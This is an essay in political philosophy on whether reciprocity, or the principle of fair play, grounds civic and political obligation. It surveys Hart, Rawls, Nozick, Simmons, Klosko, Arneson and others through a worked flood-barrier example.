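# Reciprocity among those who jointly sustain a state as a ground of civic obligation

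## What the principle of fair play says

In moral and political philosophy, the principle of fair play, which some philosophers call the principle of fairness, holds that those who benefit from others' rule-governed sacrifices in a fair scheme owe their own share of the burden. The usual examples are small. Justin Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, describes a town where train passengers are supposed to buy a ticket from a machine before they board, but nothing stops them from boarding without one. The train still runs if someone rides for free. According to the principle, though, that passenger has wronged the other riders, who followed the rule and whose fares keep the train going.

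That passenger is a free rider, someone who takes the benefits of a scheme without bearing a fair share of its burdens. The trains and their paying riders make up a cooperative scheme, a practice in which people benefit one another by following common rules that place some burden on each of them. A state seems to be such a scheme too. People obey its laws, pay its taxes and do the work that keeps its courts and hospitals open, and each of them benefits from what the others contribute. Reciprocity, the requirement to make a fair return for the benefits others help provide, would then seem to apply among them.

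Most of the world's people, however, have never paid French taxes or served on a French jury. Special obligations are duties a person has to particular people because of a relation to them. If reciprocity creates such obligations, people in France may owe one another more than they owe an equally needy and decent Peruvian. Why would sustaining the same state make them owe one another more?

Philosophers have used reciprocity to defend three conclusions, and an argument for one may not support the others. The most familiar is political obligation, a moral duty to obey the law of one's own state because it is the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) distinguishes this from legal obligation, which is a fact about a legal system. People under a tyranny have legal obligations to pay taxes, whether or not they have any moral reason to pay. Civic duty is broader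 than political obligation and includes voting, keeping informed and giving blood. Under political obligation, a legal requirement gives citizens a moral reason to comply even when the act would otherwise be morally indifferent, though weightier reasons can override it.

Reciprocity might also support egalitarian obligations, which are duties to limit inequality beyond relieving poverty. A duty to obey the law does not establish these, because citizens could obey every law of a state whose tax code leaves a few families owning nearly everything. To justify egalitarian obligations, an argument from reciprocity must show that contributors have a claim on how the scheme divides what they jointly produce.

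A further question is whether fellow citizens take priority when their interests compete with those of outsiders, people who are not recognized members of the state or scheme. A government might have to choose between better care for its own elderly and vaccines abroad that would save more lives for the same money. Even if fellow citizens owe one another something extra, it does not follow that this obligation comes first. A woman who owes a friend ten dollars has a special obligation to that friend, but she may still have to spend the money on a stranger's ambulance.

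### Hart, Rawls, and Rawls's change of mind

The idea behind fair play appears as early as Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates refuses to escape from prison after an Athenian jury has condemned him to death, partly because escape would mistreat his fellow citizens, who obey the laws from which he has benefited. According to A. John Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the first concise statement of the principle in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955).

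Hart imagined people who restrict their liberty by running a joint enterprise according to rules. He wrote that those who have submitted to the rules "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited". He called this source of rights "mutuality of restrictions" and thought political obligation was unintelligible without it. The rules may empower officials to enforce obedience, but a member owes that obedience to the other cooperating members, who hold the matching right. The free rider on the train owes something to the other passengers, though the transit company may also have a claim.

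*Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, explains why Hart put the point in terms of rights. He took a right to be a justification for controlling another person's freedom, and he wanted to show that if there are any moral rights at all, there is an equal natural right to be free. Anyone who interferes with another's freedom therefore needs a justification. A promise provides one, and so does mutual restriction, which Hart defended on the ground that the interference is fair.

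His account was brief, and Simmons lists questions it leaves open, including what counts as an enterprise and whether the obligation falls on everyone who benefits or only on those who take part. The American political philosopher John Rawls gave a fuller version in "Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play" (1964). His thesis, quoted in *Rawls, Fair Play and Legal Obligation* (2011), is that citizens' obligation to keep the law is one instance of a broader "prima facie duty of fair play". A prima facie duty holds unless something weightier overrides it.

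Rawls's definition starts from a scheme of social cooperation that is just and benefits everyone in it. The scheme yields its advantages only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates. Cooperation requires each person to sacrifice something, or at least to give up some liberty. The benefits are also "up to a certain point, free," meaning that a person who knows the others will do their part can gain without doing theirs. The clearest case is a public good, such as defense or clean air, which reaches everyone in an area whether or not they paid for it. Under these conditions, Rawls held, a person who has accepted the benefits has a duty of fair play to cooperate too.

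Rawls adds three conditions to Hart's version. The scheme must be just, its benefits must depend on nearly everyone's cooperation, and a person must have accepted those benefits, whereas for Hart it was enough to have received them. Defenders of the principle still disagree about whether acceptance is necessary.

In *The Problem of Mr. Rawls's Problem*, the Jesuit John Courtney Murray objected to the clause about near-universal cooperation. Following Aquinas, he thought it enough for social order that a minority behave well out of virtue while the law coerces the rest, which leaves it unclear why any given person must be among those who play fair. An example from Simmons answers this objection well. A community bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, though half the members could water their lawns without any drop in pressure. The ban is inefficient, but a member who waters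 in the evening still takes advantage of neighbors who are holding back in good faith, and that seems unfair even if the pressure doesn't drop. If Simmons is right, the principle doesn't need the clause. It has to work without the clause if it is to cover taxes, because one household's failure to pay will hardly ever force a school to close.

Murray's second doubt was that playing fair may be merely a good thing to do, not an obligation. Hart would have to reply that the neighbors have a right to the member's restraint, but the lawn example does not establish that right for a critic who denies it.

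Rawls himself soon stopped applying the principle to ordinary citizens. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition), he keeps the principle and makes it the source of all obligations, by which he means requirements that arise from voluntary acts. But he also writes, "There is, I believe, no political obligation, strictly speaking, for citizens generally." He cannot say what the binding act would be or who has performed it. People who run for office have plainly performed such an act, as have those who, "being better situated", have advanced their aims within the system, but most people were simply born into it.

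Rawls relied on a natural duty to cover everyone else, one that people have regardless of what they have done or received. The natural duty of justice requires people to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", and to help bring about new ones when the burden on themselves is not too great. The duty does not depend on a prior voluntary act, so it applies to the average citizen.

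The natural duty account is weak where fair play is strong. Natural duties hold between all persons, so a duty to support just institutions applies to Canada's as much as to Denmark's. Philosophers call this the particularity problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* gives the example of a citizen whose taxes would do more for justice in a poor country. The natural duty seems to recommend evading the tax and sending the money there. Rawls's phrase "apply to us" is meant to block this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the obvious rejoinder that a state's claim to jurisdiction over someone is a social fact whose moral weight still needs explaining. Fair play explains it by the benefits one has received from the sacrifices of these particular people. This is a large part of why other philosophers, most notably George Klosko, returned to the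 principle after Rawls had set it aside.

### Five conditions

Tosi rebuilds the principle from Rawls's later wording and adds the element of sacrifice from Hart and the early Rawls. On his account a person has an obligation of fair play when, and only when, five conditions hold together:

1. Rules. The scheme has rules that define each person's part, and people treat a breach as grounds for criticism.
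2. Justice. The scheme is reasonably just, and it divides its benefits and burdens fairly among its members.
3. Acceptance. The person has voluntarily accepted what the scheme provides.
4. Benefit. What the person accepted is a real benefit, and worth the cost of following the rules.
5. Sacrifice. Those who follow the rules give something up to do so.

All five conditions hold on the train. There is a known rule about tickets, everyone pays the same fare, the passenger boards willingly and knows about the ticket machine, the ride is worth more than the ticket, and the other riders have paid.

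The obligation of fair play disappears if any one of several features of the case changes, though other moral complaints may survive. If the machine were a donation box, a rider who gave nothing might be stingy but would break no rule. If the town charged one district triple, riders from that district could reasonably refuse to pay. A man whose friends carried him aboard asleep would have accepted nothing. A passenger who found that the train went only to a closed fairground would have gained nothing worth a fare. And if an endowment covered the whole cost, nobody would pay, so the passenger would have no sacrifice to match.

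Tosi deliberately leaves several terms open. Defenders of fair play can disagree about what makes a life go well, and so about what counts as a benefit, just as people who believe in consent can disagree about what counts as duress. He also thinks an unjust scheme can still bind people, as long as the injustice stays below some threshold.

The justice condition has drawn the sharpest criticism. Simmons observes that bank robbers seem able to treat one another unfairly over the loot, so the sense of fair play does not appear to depend on whether the scheme is decent. Tosi answers that consent has the same difficulty. A hitman who takes the money and then refuses to kill has broken an agreement, and whatever we say about his client's complaint also applies to the cheated robber's. This shows that fair play is no worse off than promising, but not why justice belongs in the principle.

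Simmons then considers a better rationale for the condition, that nobody should carry a full share of the burden while getting less than a full share of the benefit. But he notes that this reason releases only the people whom the scheme shortchanges, not those who do well out of it, so Rawls has asked for too much. An alternative is to let the burden vary with the benefit, so that people who get little owe little. The train example supports Simmons here, because riders from other districts still seem to owe their fares when the town overcharges one district. Whether injustice cancels everyone's obligation or only reduces that of its victims matters a great deal for actual states, since all of them treat some members unjustly.

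Tosi also argues that playing fair means treating oneself as equally subject to the same rules as the others, and that it concerns distribution only within the scheme. Two high school basketball teams can play fair even if one comes from a rich district and the other from a poor one. The game would be unfair if one team had a smaller rim, but not if it had an uncomfortable bus. On this reading, the principle is well suited to defending a duty to obey but less suited to defending equality, because a scheme must already divide benefits and burdens fairly before it can bind anyone. An egalitarian who starts from reciprocity therefore needs a further premise about what a fair division among contributors is.

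### Consent, gratitude and natural duty

Fair play resembles consent, gratitude and natural duty, and some critics think it reduces to one of them. It differs from consent because it needs no sign of agreement. Tosi, replying to one such critic, says that a passenger who strides past the ticket machine could hardly signal more clearly an unwillingness to pay. It differs from gratitude because the rules of the scheme determine what people owe in return, whereas someone who receives a gift may choose how to show thanks, and the giver has no right to repayment. It differs from a natural duty because it binds only those who have benefited, and they owe it only to the people who cooperated.

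More than one of these grounds can apply at once. A rider may have promised the company to pay the fare and also owe it to the other passengers. Rawls allows that an officeholder can have both a natural duty and an obligation of fairness to uphold the same constitution.

Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher, objected that no general principle requires people to pay for whatever benefits them. Someone may enjoy a street musician, even stop to hear more, and walk on without paying. Tosi agrees about the musician. People often benefit incidentally from what others do, but fair play, unlike gratitude, covers only benefits that come from a scheme with rules for sharing the burdens.

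### Bourgeois and the social debt

Sixty years before Hart, Léon Bourgeois, the French prime minister in 1895 and 1896, built a political program on a similar idea without any such restriction. His pamphlet *Solidarité* (1896) became the manifesto of solidarism, a movement that contemporaries described as almost the official philosophy of the Third Republic. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, who elsewhere bases egalitarian obligations on what members of a state do for one another, reconstructs Bourgeois's argument in *Solidarity* (2023).

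Bourgeois began with biology, where the specialized parts of an organism depend on one another. He called the bond between them natural solidarity. A modern society also has a division of labor, but its parts are people with reason and will, so nature alone will not coordinate them. They need moral rules for dividing the benefits and burdens of what they produce together.

Bourgeois looked for those rules by asking where an individual's advantages come from. Almost everything a person gains from using a talent depends on knowledge and institutions that earlier generations built and contemporaries maintain. Each person therefore starts out in debt to both the past and the living, which Bourgeois described as "a debt owed by each to all the rest".

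Bourgeois used what he called a quasi-contract to determine how large the debt is and who owes it. Nobody signed this contract, but its terms are those that people would have accepted if they had been consulted beforehand as free and equal parties, with no one's position counting for more than another's. Sangiovanni notes the striking likeness to Rawls, who later derived principles of justice from a choice made in ignorance of one's place in society. Bourgeois thought the parties would insist on more protection for the needy than laissez-faire economists allowed, but also, against the socialists, on private property and advancement by merit. In practice this meant progressive taxation and social insurance. People who receive more than the terms give them have a debt they are not repaying, and those who receive much less are right to feel exploited.

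On Sangiovanni's reading, Bourgeois can answer the objection that a contract nobody made binds nobody. The imaginary agreement only sets the terms of the obligation, which binds because of what people have actually contributed and received. But Bourgeois must still show that I owe others a return because their work benefited me, and Dworkin's street musician is a counterexample to the claim that benefit alone creates such a debt. Hart and Rawls narrowed the claim by requiring that the cooperation follow rules. Rawls also required that people accept the benefits, whereas Bourgeois holds that they are in debt from birth.

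Bourgeois's argument covers every member of society, including those whom Rawls's could not, and it bears directly on how a society should divide its wealth. But it makes the boundaries of that society harder to define. The sociologist Émile Durkheim, who gave a similar account of solidarity in *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893), stressed that the division of labor was becoming international. If mutual dependence is enough to create the debt, then a French mill owner in 1896 already owed part of it to the people abroad who grew the mill's cotton.

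## When receiving a benefit creates an obligation

Many of the benefits a state provides are public goods, which people receive whether or not they ask for them. Rawls held that fair play binds only those who have accepted a benefit, in which case it may not apply to these goods. Hart's wording suggests that it binds everyone who benefits, but then other people could put me in their debt by doing things for me that I never asked for.

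Suppose a hundred households live in a river valley, and most of them vote to build a flood barrier. It costs 5,000, split equally, so each household's bill is 50. The barrier protects every house in the valley, and the neighbors cannot exclude anyone. The protection is worth 200 to most households. The Hills live on a rise that the river hardly ever reaches, so the protection is worth only 30 to them. The Brooks live on low ground, where it is worth 200, but they have misread a map and believe it is worth 30 to them. Neither family wanted the barrier, and both refuse to pay.

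### Nozick's public address system

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick attacked Hart's principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example that Simmons quotes at length. Some people in your neighborhood find a public address system and decide to use it for public entertainment. They post a list that assigns one day to you and to each of the 364 other adults. On their day, each person plays records, reads news bulletins and tells amusing stories. For 138 days everyone takes their turn. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and have enjoyed some of the music and a story or two. Nozick asks whether you have to give up your day when your turn comes.

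Nozick argues that enjoying 364 days of entertainment provided by other people "surely" does not oblige you to give up a day of your own time in return. You may have known all along that the entertainment would not be worth that day to you.

Nozick is arguing against Hart's claim that benefiting from such a scheme is enough to create the obligation. The neighborhood meets Hart's conditions because it has a joint enterprise with rules, people who have contributed, and someone who has benefited. If that person still owes nothing, those conditions are not enough. Nozick concludes that consent is also needed. He writes that a person may not "just act so as to give people benefits" and charge for them afterward, whatever the purpose, and that a group may not do so either. On his view the Hills and the Brooks owe nothing, and neither does a household that knows the barrier is worth 200 to it but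 never agreed to pay.

The example does not establish that much, because the listener in it would rather have neither the broadcasts nor the duty. Nozick sees this and suggests that defenders of the principle should at least require the benefit to exceed the person's own cost. That would release only the Hills, who would pay 50 for something worth 30. But he thinks the revised principle is still wrong, and asks why you should do as much as your neighbors if they treasure the broadcasts and you find them barely worth a day.

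Simmons proposes in reply that burdens should vary with benefits. The listener who gains little might owe an hour of broadcasting, and the enthusiasts a day and a half each. In the valley, the barrier is worth 19,830 in total, so shares proportional to benefit would be about 7.50 for the Hills and a little over 50 for everyone else. At that price, the Hills too would gain more than they pay. This answers the complaint about equal shares, but it doesn't explain why the neighbors may charge the Hills at all.

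Two other replies deny that the example is a fair test. George Klosko points out that the goods in Nozick's examples are worth rather little, and thinks our reaction would change if they mattered more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Dagger replies that only participants in a cooperative practice have obligations of fair play, and that passively receiving a benefit does not make someone a participant. Dagger adds that many people participate actively without being fully aware that they are taking on an obligation. On this view, the Brooks could owe their share if they go to valley meetings and help inspect the barrier every spring, even if they have never thought that they owe anything.

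Dagger's reply explains why the occasional listener seems to owe nothing, but it has an awkward result in the barrier case. A household that knows the protection is worth 200 could avoid the obligation by staying home as a bystander, while a household that helps with inspections and then misses a payment would be in the wrong.

### Receiving and accepting

Simmons also thinks that bystanders owe nothing. He holds that people become participants by accepting the benefits, not merely receiving them. If a mad doctor kidnaps me and forces me to have an injection that makes me stronger and cleverer, I have benefited, but it would be strange to say that I accepted the benefit.

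Accepting a benefit is also different from consenting to the scheme that provides it. Simmons imagines that the water in Nozick's neighborhood has turned yellow and the residents vote to dig a public well. Jones announces that he will have nothing to do with it. The others dig the well and pay for it, and Jones goes there every night and takes water that nobody will miss. He never consented, but he looks like a perfect free rider, and Simmons thinks he owes a share of the cost because he has taken the water.

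In general, a person accepts a benefit either by trying to get it and succeeding, or by taking it "willingly and knowingly". The well makes this easy to judge, because its water is what Simmons calls "readily available", meaning that people can avoid it without inconvenience. Other benefits are "open", and people can avoid them only by changing how they live. A police patrol that keeps the streets safe is an open benefit, while a watch on my house during my vacation is readily available, since I have to request it. Nobody can try to get an open benefit that arrives anyway. To accept one, then, a person must take it willingly and knowingly, and Simmons sets a condition for each:

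1. Willingly. The person thinks the benefit is worth its price and does not regard it as forced on her.
2. Knowingly. The person understands that the benefit comes from a cooperative scheme.

A household that is glad to have the barrier at a price of 50, and knows that its neighbors paid for it, has accepted the protection and owes its share. A household that assumes the national government built the barrier has accepted nothing from its neighbors and owes them nothing. The Hills and the Brooks owe nothing because they think the price is too high. The Brooks' belief is false, but Simmons says such a belief is incompatible with acceptance even when it is false.

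He then argues that few citizens accept what their state provides. Many barely notice it. Others think the benefits aren't worth high taxes, service in foreign wars or laws against private pleasures. Even in democracies, he says, people commonly think of public services as something they buy from the government with their taxes, so they don't meet the second condition. He concludes that fair play accounts for the political obligations of at most "a very few citizens in a very few actual states".

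This is a claim about what people believe, and Simmons's evidence is his impression of his fellow citizens. Arneson (2011), in *Doubting and Defending the Principle of Fairness*, has the opposite impression. He thinks most people who pay their taxes and generally obey the law see themselves as contributing to something for the good of all. Whether a state really is such a scheme is a separate question. But even if Simmons is right about what people think, his account has the odd consequence that a taxpayer can lose an obligation just by coming to resent the tax, though her neighbors do as much for her as before.

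Simmons knows that ordinary judgments about free riding go against him here, and he tries to explain them away. In another of his neighborhood examples, residents have to do yard work on weekends to keep the place attractive. Oscar refuses because he likes crabgrass and scraggly bushes. Willie refuses because, although he enjoys a neat neighborhood, he would rather live in an ugly one than give up his time. The neighbors would call Willie a free rider. Simmons thinks they would be mistaken, and compares Willie with Sam, a salesman who works in the neighborhood all day and enjoys its beauty just as much. Nobody would expect Sam to do yard work, even if the residents' council made him an honorary member.

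I doubt that Willie's case shows that acceptance is necessary. Like the Hills, he is burdened more by the work than the benefit is worth to him, so he is already exempt under Nozick's suggested condition. To test whether acceptance matters in its own right, we need someone whose benefit outweighs the burden but who has not accepted it. The Brooks are such a household, and on Simmons's view they owe no more than the Hills do.

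### Goods that nobody can refuse

Arneson drops the acceptance requirement for goods of this kind. His example is a village whose farmers take turns standing guard against bandits. The guards protect everyone in the valley, so no villager can accept or refuse the protection. He argues that requiring voluntary acceptance in such a case means asking for a choice that no one has.

Arneson holds that when people could have negotiated beforehand, but the benefactor went ahead without asking, the benefit is a gift and creates no debt. People therefore owe nothing in another of Nozick's examples, in which a group throws books into their houses and then demands payment. For this reason Arneson limits the principle to nonexcludable goods, those that a group can hardly provide to some of its members while keeping them from others. The barrier is one such good. Arneson also finds one in the train example,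 even though a guard could keep people off the train. When riders pay on their honor, the railway saves the cost of inspectors, and all the riders enjoy the lower fare.

The Brooks owe 50 on this view. Arneson separates whether an act is wrong from whether the person is to blame for it. If I take your car without permission, I act wrongly even if I mean you no harm. Similarly, people with "weird views" who fail to see that defense or the rule of law is good for them are free riders if they don't pay. They may be blameless, though sometimes they are to blame for their ignorance.

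The Hills' case exposes a problem with the wording of Arneson's principle. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, quotes an earlier version, from 1982, which applies when a good "is worth its cost to each recipient". Read strictly, this version would obligate no one, because the good is worth only 30 to the Hills, less than their bill. The neighbors could restore the obligation only by cutting that bill to below 30. The 2011 version seems to give a more sensible result. In it, Arneson says that forcing a person to pay would be unjustified if the good were not worth its cost to her, which releases the Hills but leaves the others obligated.

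Some critics doubt that people who do nothing can take advantage of anyone. The political philosopher David Estlund objects that free riders must take something, while most citizens only receive benefits. Arneson responds with the example of a robbery in which the cash register springs open and money flies into a bystander's lap. She did not seek the money, but it would be wrong for her to keep it. The analogy is imperfect because the money already belongs to someone and she can return it, whereas the Brooks cannot return their safety. But it shows that doing nothing can be wrong. Whether it is wrong in the Brooks' case depends on whether the neighbors have a claim to the 50, which is the question in dispute.

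Christopher Wellman, another critic, finds it paternalistic to coerce people because of benefits they did not choose. Arneson replies that paternalism restricts people for their own good, whereas the neighbors make the Brooks pay for the barrier for the sake of those who have already paid. If the Brooks do not pay their 50, the other 99 households must each pay about 0.50 more. This seems to answer the charge of paternalism, though the neighbors are still overruling the Brooks' own judgment of what the barrier is worth to them.

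### Goods that everyone needs

If the broadcasts in Nozick's neighborhood were worth more than a day's work to every resident, Arneson's principle would seem to require each of them to take a turn. Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, thinks that even this would be objectionable. There is something questionable about limiting a person's liberty to give him what he could easily do without, even when he comes out ahead. Klosko calls such things discretionary goods. Presumptive goods are those that anyone can be assumed to need for an acceptable life, such as physical security, protection from a hostile environment and the satisfaction of basic bodily needs. On his view, people who receive a nonexcludable good have to contribute, whether or not they accepted it, under three conditions:

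1. The good is worth the effort of providing it.
2. The good is presumptive.
3. The scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

Klosko tests the conditions by replacing Nozick's records and jokes with a vital benefit. The rulers of the surrounding territories have announced that they will massacre the inhabitants of a small country. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service for men and women, with yearly reserve duty. One man would rather go about his business as usual, and enough others serve to keep him safe. He is as much a bystander as Nozick's listener, since the scheme has sprung up around him. But Klosko says the man plainly has an obligation to serve, unless something weightier overrides it, and most people will probably agree.

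Klosko applies the first condition to the community as a whole. The benefits must obviously outweigh the burdens, so a hopeless defense does not meet the condition. He thinks the defenders of the Alamo, the Texan fort that a Mexican army overran in 1836, could not have obligated a dissenter to stay and die with them. But a commander may send a few soldiers on a mission that will burden them more than it benefits them, if the campaign as a whole is worth it and the soldiers are chosen fairly.

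The barrier passes easily, with a total value of 19,830 against a cost of 5,000, and flood protection is a presumptive good, so the Brooks owe 50. The Hills have a better claim to be exempt than the soldiers on the mission, who needed their country's defense as much as anyone, because the Hills have never needed the barrier much. Klosko allows in a footnote that a person is free of the obligation if nobody can show that the good benefits them enough. The Hills have a strong case under this exception, though they would have to overcome a presumption that they benefit like everyone else.

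### A natural duty in disguise?

Klosko's emphasis on what people need has led critics to suspect that his theory no longer grounds the obligation in fair play. Simmons wrote in 2005 that the theory rests on "some unacknowledged natural duty" to help make important goods available in our society. If defense is so important, perhaps we should help provide it because other people need it, whatever we have received ourselves. John Horton and Leslie Green have made similar objections.

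Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, compares three cases. Anne lives in a community whose members take on burdens to defend her. Ben lives outside the protected area. If neither contributes, the members have a stronger complaint against Anne, although the need for defense is the same in both cases. Carl lives in another country, which defends him, and he owes his contribution there. Reciprocity easily distinguishes among the three, whereas a natural duty to supply defense to those who need it would not.

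Klosko also argues that natural duties are too weak to require what states ask. People deserve condemnation for letting a man drown in a swimming pool to save their shoes, but not for staying out of a burning building that is about to collapse, though the life inside is worth just as much. Duties of rescue do not require great sacrifices, and a soldier may lose his life in military service. Klosko thinks reciprocity can require more because others bear comparable burdens for the soldier's sake.

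Ben is an imperfect test because Simmons described the hidden duty as one to supply essential goods "locally", and Ben lives somewhere else. Klosko fairly complains that Simmons never explains this restriction, but the Hills are a better test because they live in the right place and benefit little. They live in the valley, 50 is a modest sum, and their neighbors could drown, so a local duty to help supply essential goods would presumably apply to them as much as to anyone. Klosko's theory can release them because they gain so little. The two theories therefore give different answers, so his is not the natural duty under another name.

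The importance of the good has a limited role in Klosko's theory. People normally have a right to decide whether to join a scheme, and Klosko holds that an indispensable good overrides this right. The obligation itself comes from what others have done to provide the good. The Hills may also have a natural duty to help endangered neighbors, which would apply even if the Hills gained nothing from the barrier.

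These cases will not persuade those who, like Simmons, think that Anne owes nothing either. Klosko adds a case in which Adam breathes clean air because his compatriots limit their driving and fit their cars with catalytic converters. One more polluting car would make no detectable difference, so Adam hurts nobody by refusing to join in, yet he looks like a typical free rider. Klosko's allies disagree about this case. Arneson holds that it is not unfair to take the benefit without complying if complying would do nobody any good. The disagreement doesn't affect the barrier, since the neighbors can always use another 50, but it matters for any scheme that requires restraint instead of money.

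### Which demands can a scheme make of everyone?

Cullity wants a defense that does not depend on sharing such reactions. He begins with two cases. In the first, a man leaves his shoes outside his house overnight and in the morning finds them beautifully repaired, with a bill from enterprising elves. In the second, pollution from fishing boats is harming the catch in a lake. All the fishermen but one agree to stop polluting and to pay toward the cleanup. The one who refuses says that he never chose to be benefited and that the others can find another lake. Cullity thinks the man with the shoes may refuse to pay but the fisherman may not, although neither asked for the benefit.

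Cullity's explanation is a test he calls fair generalization. A scheme's demand fails the test if practically everyone would be worse off were people to recognize it along with every other demand that fairness would then require them to recognize. The elves' demand fails because anyone who did a stranger an unsolicited favor worth its price could also demand payment, and commerce on those terms would be so inefficient that it would impoverish almost everyone. The fishermen's demand passes because it generalizes to a rule that each person makes a fair sacrifice to preserve the livelihood of all, which would leave practically everyone better off. According to Cullity, a person acts unfairly if she refuses to pay when the demand passes this test, the scheme distributes its requirements fairly, and the benefit is worth its cost.

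The barrier seems to pass the test, so the Brooks owe 50, but the Hills do not because the barrier isn't worth 50 to them. A contractor who sandbagged every door overnight and sent out invoices would fail for the same reason as the elves. The test explains why some unrequested benefits create debts, and it needs no separate rule about nonexcludable goods. But its verdict depends on which other demands are similar enough to count. The demand generalizes well if the barrier is compared with other joint protection against a shared danger, but if the comparison includes any improvement that a majority of neighbors happens to want, the public address system passes too. Cullity's appeal to fairness in choosing the comparison may be reasonable, but an opponent could dispute the choice.

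### When a refusal is mistaken

Sangiovanni modifies Simmons's position. He agrees that someone can have good reason to turn down a benefit that isn't worth the burden it brings, but he adds that the person's belief that it isn't worth the burden must be true as well as blameless. Someone whose belief is false but blameless is still a free rider, though they have an excuse.

This changes the verdict on the Brooks. They owe 50 and wrong their neighbors by refusing to pay. If the map was misleading and they read it carefully, they have an excuse, and their neighbors shouldn't blame them. They have no excuse if they threw away a surveyor's letter because they suspected what it said. Sangiovanni applies the same idea to the 2016 strikes by junior doctors in Britain over a new government contract. A doctor who identified with the profession and didn't strike because she wrongly thought the contract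 was good would be free riding on her colleagues, but she would not be blameworthy if her mistake was innocent.

The truth requirement also removes the odd result that people can escape an obligation by resenting it. If a citizen wrongly thinks that the courts are worth less to her than her taxes, she still owes her share. The number of people who have obligations of fair play now depends on how many actually benefit enough, rather than on how many have the attitudes Simmons describes.

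Sangiovanni's other amendment is that even people whose belief is true are not permitted to refuse if refusing would be wrong on independent grounds. For example, a refusal might impose unreasonably large burdens on others, or it might do no harm by itself but be impossible to generalize suitably. He cites Cullity for the importance of generalizing, though Cullity's test applies to the scheme's demand rather than to the refusal.

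In the original valley, the Hills can still refuse. If they don't pay, the other 99 households must each pay about 0.50 more, which is a reasonable cost. And if every household in the Hills' position refused, only the Hills would drop out, so the others would still build the barrier.

Suppose that eighty of the hundred households live on the rise, where the barrier is worth 30 to each, and twenty live on the low ground, where it is worth 200 to each. The barrier is still worth building, since its total value is 6,400 and it costs 5,000. Any one household on the rise can refuse without much effect. But if all eighty refuse, the other twenty would have to pay 250 each for protection worth 200, so they would have no reason to build the barrier. Refusing was harmless in the Hills' case, but here it looks like something that could not be generalized, and on Sangiovanni's view that could make it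 wrong for any of the eighty to refuse.

Yet it is hard to see how reciprocity could require these families to pay 50 for something worth 30 to them. The extra 20 seems to come from a duty to protect their neighbors rather than a duty to return a benefit. So the suspicion that Simmons raised about Klosko has more force against this amendment. Charging in proportion to benefit would avoid the difficulty. Each household on the rise would then pay about 23 and each one on the low ground about 156, and every household would get more from the barrier than it paid.

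Sangiovanni holds that even when an obligation arises without acceptance, whether others may enforce it is a separate question. Arneson separates the two questions less sharply, since he thinks any moral obligation is in principle enforceable, provided that the penalties are proportionate to what is at stake and to how much the person is to blame. On this view, the valley might collect the 50 from the Brooks but keep any fine small if their mistake was innocent.

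The requirement of a true belief is easiest to apply when the mistake is about a fact, such as the height of the Brooks' land. Oscar, who likes crabgrass, has made no such mistake. If his neighbors told him that trim lawns were worth his weekends anyway, they would be claiming to know better than he does what is good for him. Disputes about taxes and armies often involve disagreements about both the facts and what is worth having. A citizen who objects to paying for a large army may have underestimated the danger of invasion, and evidence could show her that she has. But she may also understand the danger and think that a little more safety is not worth the price. If she is right about what it is worth to her, she is in the same position as the Hills.

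## Whether a state is a cooperative scheme, and what it may ask

The hundred households in the valley could meet in one hall, and each knows who paid for the barrier. France has almost seventy million people, hardly any of whom have met, and they pay taxes to a government that spends the money on thousands of things. Most of them may well benefit enough to satisfy Klosko or Sangiovanni. But fair play applies only among people who cooperate, so if the French are not cooperating, they have no share of the burden to take on. Even if they are, a French citizen might prefer to repay the others in a way the law does not prescribe.

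### Fellow cooperators or customers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons still thinks that modern political societies are too large and impersonal to count as cooperative enterprises, but size alone can hardly disqualify them. Brookes Brown (2023) describes a runner, Miguel, who jogs at night in a park that a neighborhood watch keeps safe. He never agreed to patrol, and the watch has thousands of volunteers, so his failure to help adds nothing noticeable to anyone's burden. Brown still finds something troubling about his behavior. Most of the volunteers will never meet him, but most train passengers never meet one another either, and one who rides without paying still seems to wrong the rest.

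Members of a large society may not intend to cooperate. Shopkeepers who leave their lights on all night to deter burglars also make the street safer for people walking home. Those people owe nothing toward the electricity bill, because the shopkeepers were only looking after their own shops. Arneson reports Simmons's objection that without the right intentions there is no cooperative practice, and so no obligation, however much people benefit. Simmons thinks taxpayers commonly see themselves as customers buying services from a central authority, and if they do, they no more intend to cooperate than the shopkeepers do.

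Buying services is a poor description of what citizens do. Unlike customers, taxpayers can't take their money elsewhere. A street is also safe at night largely because most of the people on it don't rob anyone, and a government can't supply that restraint by itself for a fee. But Simmons's claim is about how citizens see themselves, and they may be mistaken.

Arneson agrees that intentions matter and thinks most taxpayers have the right ones. For people who have never considered the question, he thinks a "latent intention" may be enough, meaning that they would accept, if someone explained it to them, that they are engaged in what amounts to a cooperative practice. He concedes that fair play creates no obligations among people who would still think like customers after the explanation. People with only a latent intention do still pay their taxes, so owing them something because of an intention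 they would have had is less odd than it may seem. Dagger's point about recipients, that people can take part in a practice without noticing that they are taking on an obligation, seems just as plausible for contributors.

Another critic, Durning, suspects that a society's benefits don't depend on cooperation. He compares a society whose members do what the law requires, for whatever reason, with one whose members obey "because the law says to do it". If both enjoy the same benefits, there is no reason to credit those benefits to cooperation rather than mere compliance. Suppose the valley hires a collector who can seize the boat of any household that doesn't pay. The barrier holds back just as much water whether the neighbors pay because they fear for their boats or because it's fair.

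This shows only that the barrier's builders could have acted out of fear. I am in debt to the friend who drove me to the airport, even though a taxi would have taken me there as quickly. Durning is right that the barrier itself is no evidence of its builders' motives, but other evidence may be available. For instance, if most households had paid before anyone hired the collector, they did not pay out of fear of losing a boat.

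Dagger and David Lefkowitz, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, reply to Durning by asking whether a polity could survive if its members saw one another only as buyers of government services who comply under threat. One reason to doubt it is that someone has to carry out the threats. If the tax inspectors also work only from fear, someone has to threaten them too, so at some point the state needs people who do their part without being threatened. But this argument might establish cooperation only among officials.

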